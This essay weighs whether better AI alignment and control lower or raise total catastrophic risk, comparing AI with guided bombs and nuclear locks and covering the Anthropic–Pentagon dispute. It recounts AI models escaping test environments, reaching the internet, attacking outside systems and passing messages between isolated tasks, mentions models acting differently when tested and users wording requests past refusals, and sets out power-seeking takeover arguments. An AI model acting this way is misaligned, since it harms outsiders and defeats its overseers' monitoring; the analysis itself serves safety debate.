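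A question to a chatbot is a trivial harm compared with the attack on Hugging Face, but it alarmed OpenAI because its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. In a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company said it would pause training, evaluation and any work with tools for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tried to break through the defences itself. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, observes that the escape suggested the improvements announced in August had not been enough.

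OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). It now trains its frontier models offline, inside several layers of isolation, and uses its strongest models to look for ways out. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published later that month, describes how these models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and passed messages between tasks that were meant to be separate.

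Under the rules OpenAI published on 18 November, a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Three days before work resumed, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company said it was still working towards a full safety case of the sort that aviation and nuclear power require.

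### Control as a condition of use

The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, roughly a third of the time between the discovery of the July attack and 1 October. This was a real delay for a company in a race with others. But the pauses stopped the development of new models, while customers kept using those already released. On 5 November, five weeks after work resumed, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work that is listed on the company's *Safety* news page.

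President Kennedy paused sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies and similarly resumed once he had a plan for locks. OpenAI set itself a stricter condition by promising to test its repair, not just plan one. In both cases, the people who wanted to go ahead also decided how much control was enough. Neither pause shows what they would have done if an adequate remedy had taken years to develop.

OpenAI's new monitoring is a fairly cheap remedy, adding about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. When a developer can buy acceptable control at that price, poor control gives it a reason to spend more rather than stop. Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down, although its September assessment supported a coordinated, verifiable way of pacing frontier development.

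AI developers also have less reason than a gas-using army to fear their own technology. At Loos, the changing wind blew gas onto the army that had released it. When AI agents escaped, much of the direct harm fell on outsiders, such as Hugging Face and the security company whose database Mythos 5 entered. Bad publicity and the threat of regulation make the developer bear some of that harm, but probably not all of it. An AI model is also useful to paying customers every day, even if it occasionally does something dangerous, whereas gas was of doubtful use to most armies even when the wind was right.

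## Where the comparison with controllable AI holds and where it fails

Alignment techniques are methods for getting an AI system to do what its developers or users want. Nielsen argues that they make a dangerous technology worth having, just as a firing system makes a nuclear bomb worth having. His example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Users soon got it to repeat racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. If ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, Nielsen writes, newspapers would still be giving AI only minor mentions. Alignment made chatbots acceptable to customers, investors and governments, which he thinks speeds up the building of far more dangerous systems.

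*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) argues that the main danger is the power AI confers, whether people or runaway machines wield it. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) calls alignment "market-supplied safety". Companies pay for it because customers punish misbehaving AI, much as passengers punish unsafe airlines. They have far less reason to pay for defences against, say, a virus that someone designs with the help of a well-behaved AI. Nielsen does not tell alignment researchers to stop. In 2023 he was "genuinely torn" between the view that their work may be the only way to build safe systems and the view that it may hasten a bad outcome for little gain in safety.

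### From better alignment to more misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe the dilemma for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a hypothetical AI much better than people at practically every kind of intellectual work. An AGI with goals its designers did not intend might take control from humanity, while one that did what people wanted would give enormous power to whoever directed it. The philosopher Simon Friederich made the second point in 2023, writing in a passage they quote that a completely aligned AGI "tries to do what its operators want, whatever that is". A group with a near-monopoly on such systems could subjugate everyone else.

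Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung share the worry that alignment makes misuse easier, but do not think this follows from the definition of alignment alone. Developers could align an AGI with one person, with a company, or with everyone whose interests count morally, and in the last case there would be no outsiders for it to harm. Whether alignment makes misuse easier therefore depends on the techniques developers use.

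In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known technique for controlling a model's behaviour, people compare pairs of answers and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. In constitutional AI, a language model compares the answers instead. In representation engineering, researchers find the pattern of activity inside a model that corresponds to a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it. All three give fine control, and a designer can use them to make a model more deceitful as well as more honest. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", the paper that introduced the second technique, warns that its methods "make it easier to train pernicious systems".

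Alignment also helps wrongdoers more directly. Someone who wants to make a poison gets more from a model that answers helpfully and truthfully than from one that rambles or invents things. Companies train their models to refuse such requests, but users keep finding wordings that get past the refusals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential alignment techniques probably do raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. They call the matter "necessarily speculative", since they reviewed only a few techniques and applied them to a hypothetical system.

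Inchul Yum made a similar argument in 2024 about language agents, AI systems that act with a language model at their core. Yum argued that a design that makes these agents easier to align also makes them easier for malicious people to use. Yum weighed likely benefits, such as better cancer detection, against harms such as cyberattacks and wider surveillance, and concluded that progress on alignment would probably make the world less safe.

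In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini replies that Yum made the wrong comparison. Kirk-Giannini, who co-wrote the proposal that Yum criticised, agrees that alignment may increase misuse. But he argues that cancer detection and surveillance will improve with AI in general, whether or not anyone solves alignment, so they should count only as far as alignment changes how likely they are. He adds that Yum's list of harms leaves out a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, which is the main thing alignment is supposed to prevent. Yum had suggested that misaligned systems are often fairly harmless, like translation software that mangles a name. Kirk-Giannini answers that people who fear misalignment are worried about capable agents that competently pursue an unintended goal.

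### Operators use what they trust

Operators of weapons and of AI both avoid using systems they do not trust. The US Air Force bought Predators but turned down a small flying weapon that would have chosen its own targets. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a similar reason for refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude models in fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that today's best AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for this. He supported partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine, thought that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to American defence, and offered to help the Pentagon make the technology more reliable. Fortune (2026) reports that he blamed the "basic unpredictability" of current models and said Anthropic was "not categorically against" fully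 autonomous weapons.

Better control would, by Amodei's own account, remove much of his objection to a new kind of weapon, though he also wanted oversight and safeguards that do not yet exist. He also refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans, because powerful AI can assemble scattered, harmless-looking records into a full picture of anyone's life. That refusal had little to do with reliability, and more reliable models would strengthen the case for it.

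Public opinion follows a similar pattern. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, from decision support to killing without human control. Support fell as the AI took over more of the decision, and fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. People who thought AI beneficial in general were much more supportive of its military uses. Good experiences with a reliable chatbot might therefore make voters more tolerant of military AI, although the survey does not establish causation. Contrary to what the researchers expected, people who saw greater risks in AI were also somewhat more supportive of military uses, perhaps because they thought their country could not safely do without it.

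Armies also use AI that they know to be unreliable. The Israeli army approved Lavender for general use after its own check suggested that about a tenth of the people the system marked were not members of Hamas. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) suggest that wars could push governments to deploy AI before it is safe, but they also note that armed forces prefer reliable and predictable systems. They think which pressure prevails depends on how much safety measures would reduce speed and capability. They describe this as the most speculative part of their analysis.

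People can also trust AI more than its reliability justifies. An air force can drop hundreds of guided bombs to find out how often they work, but nobody can test an AI model in the same way for rare, catastrophic misbehaviour, and a model may behave differently when it judges that it is being tested. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mention the danger that a fairly effective alignment technique gives a false impression of safety and makes people careless. AI would then resemble the drones that leaders believed to be more precise than they were. People would use it more because they thought they could control it, but the risk from each use would hardly fall.

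### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, directed the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

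On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case.

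In the dispute over reliability, Anthropic doubted that Claude would do what a commander wanted, while the Pentagon doubted that Anthropic would let it. Like the Pentagon, Pakistani officials distrusted the supplier, suspecting that American locks for their nuclear weapons contained a hidden switch. The ruling therefore supports the idea that armed forces want control over a system before they rely on it, with the qualification that they want to hold that control themselves.

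The appeals court ruling is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the judges were deciding whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable, not whether Anthropic had planned any sabotage. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice by the company. In August a federal judge in California, ruling on a parallel designation under a different law, had found that the Pentagon illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the government's record of its reasons as "slim" in its opening. If retaliation was the real motive, the case provides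 little evidence about whether reliability governs military use.

The dispute also concerned only two uses. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon and other security agencies were already using Claude extensively for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic did not consent to the model's use in one kind of weapon because control over it was imperfect, but agencies were still using it for much of the work around weapons.

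### Rivals who will supply or deploy it anyway

States have often acquired a weapon because an enemy had it or might soon get it. AI companies compete for customers in a similar way. OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's demands while their rival Anthropic held out, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. A developer that thinks its model is too unreliable for some purpose can withhold it, but the customer may buy another company's model instead.

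War adds to the pressure. In April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed one company's financial losses against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

Rivalry fits Nielsen's comparison with nuclear weapons, but it also undermines part of his argument. If competition drives companies and armies to deploy AI whether or not they can control it, better control does little to increase use and may make that use safer. The worry that alignment encourages use is most serious where a lack of control would otherwise have deterred people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect races between companies or states to increase the risks from both misalignment and misuse,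 because competitors in a hurry neglect both.

### Control serves whoever holds it

A guided bomb is as accurate for an aggressor as for a defender, and a permissive action link does not restrain a president who has the codes. Obedient AI would also work for whoever controls it, but many more people may be in a position to give it orders. Anyone who can type to a model can try to trick it into helping with a crime. Someone who can retrain it can remove its refusals, and someone with access to its internal workings can change almost any of its tendencies. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry especially about designers, who have the most access and skill and could also be coerced by a dictator.

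An AI's obedience may not be enough to help a wrongdoer much, because making a biological weapon takes laboratory skill and equipment as well as information. Two studies in 2024 found that people who planned a biological attack with a language model did not produce plans that were significantly more workable than those of people who had only the internet. But those models were much weaker than today's. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite tests by AI companies in 2025 that found newer models more useful for such work.

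Nielsen takes seriously the reply that defenders will have obedient AI too, and that governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA or watch for outbreaks. But he doubts that defence can keep up, and compares the problem to fire, which is much easier to start than to protect a city from. The United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety by 2014. He observes that societies change building materials, install alarms and pay for fire brigades, rather than trying to make matches that can't burn the wrong things. These measures take decades.

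### A bomb in storage does nothing

The weapons cases rest on the assumption that a poorly controlled weapon is safe as long as nobody uses it, which is roughly true of bombs, apart from accidents and theft. An air force that cannot hit a factory without flattening the surrounding district can leave its bombs in the depot. With a misaligned AI, the fear is that the system will cause harm without anyone ordering it to act.

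Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung defend the usual reasoning, which starts from the fact that power and resources help with almost any goal. An AI that could plan well would recognise this. If it could also overpower humanity, and its goals gave it no reason to spare people, it would have a strong incentive to take control. Critics reply that seizing extreme power has drawbacks and may serve a goal no better than modest power would. They also suggest that training may produce a bundle of habits suited to particular situations rather than a single goal that the AI pursues relentlessly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that the drawbacks would be small for a sufficiently superior AI, and that a bundle of habits could include seeking power if that had helped in training. They claim only that the argument is credible, and accept that establishing it would take much more evidence.

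Nuclear weapons have also gone out of control, within limits. Nielsen recounts that the designers of an American hydrogen bomb tested at Bikini Atoll in 1954 expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation. But the bomb could not then choose another target, and the United States kept its hydrogen bombs despite the error.

A misaligned AI is also harder to leave unused than a bomb. Developers must run a model to train and test it, and the recent escapes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments happened at that stage. Once businesses depend on a system, switching it off also becomes expensive. Poor control can therefore reduce harm from weapons by preventing their use, but in a sufficiently capable AI it could itself cause a catastrophe.

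### Civilian uses and cheap copies

Unlike guided bombs, AI has many uses unrelated to violence, such as writing software and answering medical questions, so better control brings large benefits that the weapons cases lack. These uses also make it unlikely that countries will forgo AI. A general loses little by leaving gas shells in a warehouse, but a country that renounced AI until it was perfectly controllable would give up medicines and economic growth.

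Useful and dangerous abilities are often the same. Nielsen gives the example of Evo 2, a model trained on the genomes of about 128,000 organisms and viruses. Its developers left out of the training data every virus that infects animals, plants or other organisms with complex cells, which made the model very bad at designing viruses that infect people. But gene therapy needs viruses that can enter human cells and escape the immune system, so companies have a commercial reason to train that ability back in. The developers had published the model and its training code, and warned that further training might undo the precaution.

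The problem is worse for AI because it is easier to copy. A state that learns how to build a nuclear weapon still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which existing nuclear powers guard fairly well. Anyone who obtains an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run it on suitable computers and retrain it. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent only a few hundred dollars to make an openly available language model much more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. Techniques for controlling AI spread too. Nielsen points out that if he knows how to build a well-behaved superintelligent AI, President Putin can have one built, and Putin would have very different ideas about what it should refuse.

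In one respect, software is easier to control than a bomb. A company that keeps a model on its own computers can monitor what customers ask for, cut off a suspicious customer within minutes, and correct a fault in every copy at once. No arms exporter can do that with missiles it has delivered. The company loses this advantage once the weights are public or stolen.

### When better control lowers total risk

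Kirk-Giannini's reply to Yum leads to a simple test. Better control lowers total risk only if it removes more risk from misaligned AI than it adds through misuse:

M₀ − M₁ > U₁ − U₀,

where *M* is the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI, *U* is the chance of one from misuse, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the situation without and with the improvement.

Suppose a new technique makes each AI system ten times less likely to cause a catastrophe by itself. Because people trust the systems more, they deploy twice as many, so the total risk from misalignment falls by 80 percent rather than 90. Wrongdoers also have twice as many systems to exploit, and each is twice as likely to carry out a malicious plan successfully, so the risk from misuse quadruples. The table applies these changes to two invented starting points.

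| Situation | Risk from misaligned AI | Risk from misuse | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High misalignment risk, poor control | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| High misalignment risk, better control | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Low misalignment risk, poor control | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Low misalignment risk, better control | 0.4% | 4% | 4.4% |

The same technique nearly halves the total risk in one case and raises it by almost half in the other. With these assumptions, it reduces the total only if the risk from misalignment starts out at least 3.75 times as large as the risk from misuse. (Adding the two risks slightly overstates the total, because both catastrophes could happen.)

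Severity matters too. If a catastrophe from misuse did half as much harm as one from misalignment, better control would barely change expected harm in the second case. People who think misaligned AI could end humanity, while misuse would more often kill millions, therefore have reason to favour better control even when it raises the overall chance of catastrophe.

The result also depends on what would happen without the technique. Kirk-Giannini assumes AI research would continue at its normal rate. Nielsen's comparison with bombs suggests it would not. If nobody would deploy AI they could not control, both risks would start near zero, and the technique would account for the whole 6 percent in the table's second row. Recent events fit Kirk-Giannini's assumption better. After their models broke into outside systems, Anthropic kept developing new ones and OpenAI paused for a matter of weeks.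 But these companies had already made their products obedient enough to sell, so Tay is a better guide to what happens when a chatbot fails in front of its customers from the start.

The answer can change as AI becomes more capable. METR attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models mainly to their limited abilities. More capable models could move the world from the second case towards the first, though they would also be more useful to people who want to do harm.

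### Obedience and refusal

Developers can train an AI to refuse requests for serious harm even from its own operator, whereas a lock on a bomb checks only whether the code is right. This difference could change the result of the test. In the low-risk case, suppose refusals stop half of the malicious plans that would otherwise succeed. The risk from misuse then rises only to 2 percent, and the total risk falls from 3 percent to 2.4 percent. Better control would reduce the total only if refusals stopped at least a little over a third of such plans.

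Companies usually train a model for obedience and refusal together, by trying to make it helpful, honest and harmless. These aims conflict whenever a user wants something harmful, and people exploit the conflict when they try to trick a model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung fear that training could only partly succeed, making an AI obedient enough to carry out a complicated plan but leaving its refusals easy to defeat.

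They see more promise in robustness research, which tries to keep a model's behaviour stable when it meets unfamiliar or hostile inputs. This makes the model harder to trick without directing it towards any particular person's goals. They also favour what researchers call AI control, which means placing safeguards around a model so that it does little harm even if it tries to get round them. Despite the name, it does not mean making the model more obedient. Developers could also catch some misuse by combining these safeguards with information about who is using a system and how.

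An AI could also be aligned with people's goals as they are at one time, so that it does not follow every later change. A would-be dictator needs an AI that stays obedient throughout a long plan, and an AI with fixed goals might stop cooperating partway. But people have good reasons to change their minds, and an AI that kept its old goals could then become misaligned. Narrow goals with a clear end, such as finishing one task tonight, might reduce the danger of a takeover without making the AI follow every new order.

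Many safety researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct their goals. A thief could use that corrigibility to give a stolen model new goals. An AI that refused any change to its values would be harder to misuse, but its developers would also have trouble repairing it if those values were wrong.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect some non-technical measures, such as mandatory risk assessments by outsiders, clear liability for damage and less competition between developers, to reduce one risk without raising the other. Publishing a model's weights is harder to judge. It helps independent safety researchers and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies, but it also lets anyone remove the model's refusals, as its designers can.

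### Who decides what an AI refuses

When an AI is built to refuse certain orders, some control passes from the operator to whoever chose which orders it refuses. Nielsen doubts that armed forces will accept such limits. The history of nuclear locks supports his doubt, since American presidents rejected a second key that would have limited their own power to fire.

In Anthropic's case the limits were terms in a contract, although the Pentagon feared that the company would also build them into Claude. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty for commanders when it keeps control over lawful military uses. On this view, elected leaders and the law should set the limits because nobody voted for the company. By contrast, FIRE (2026), a free-speech organisation,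 argued in a brief to the California court with several other groups that the American constitution protects Anthropic's design choices, including Claude's safeguards, so the government may not punish the company for them.

Letting the operator decide would bring back the problem that refusal is supposed to solve, particularly if the operator is a government that writes its own laws. Amodei noted that some of the surveillance he objected to is currently legal, because officials can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. But a company can also choose badly or in its own interest, and Amodei does not think a private company should decide such questions in the long run. According to Fortune, he said Congress must set the limits but is slow to act.
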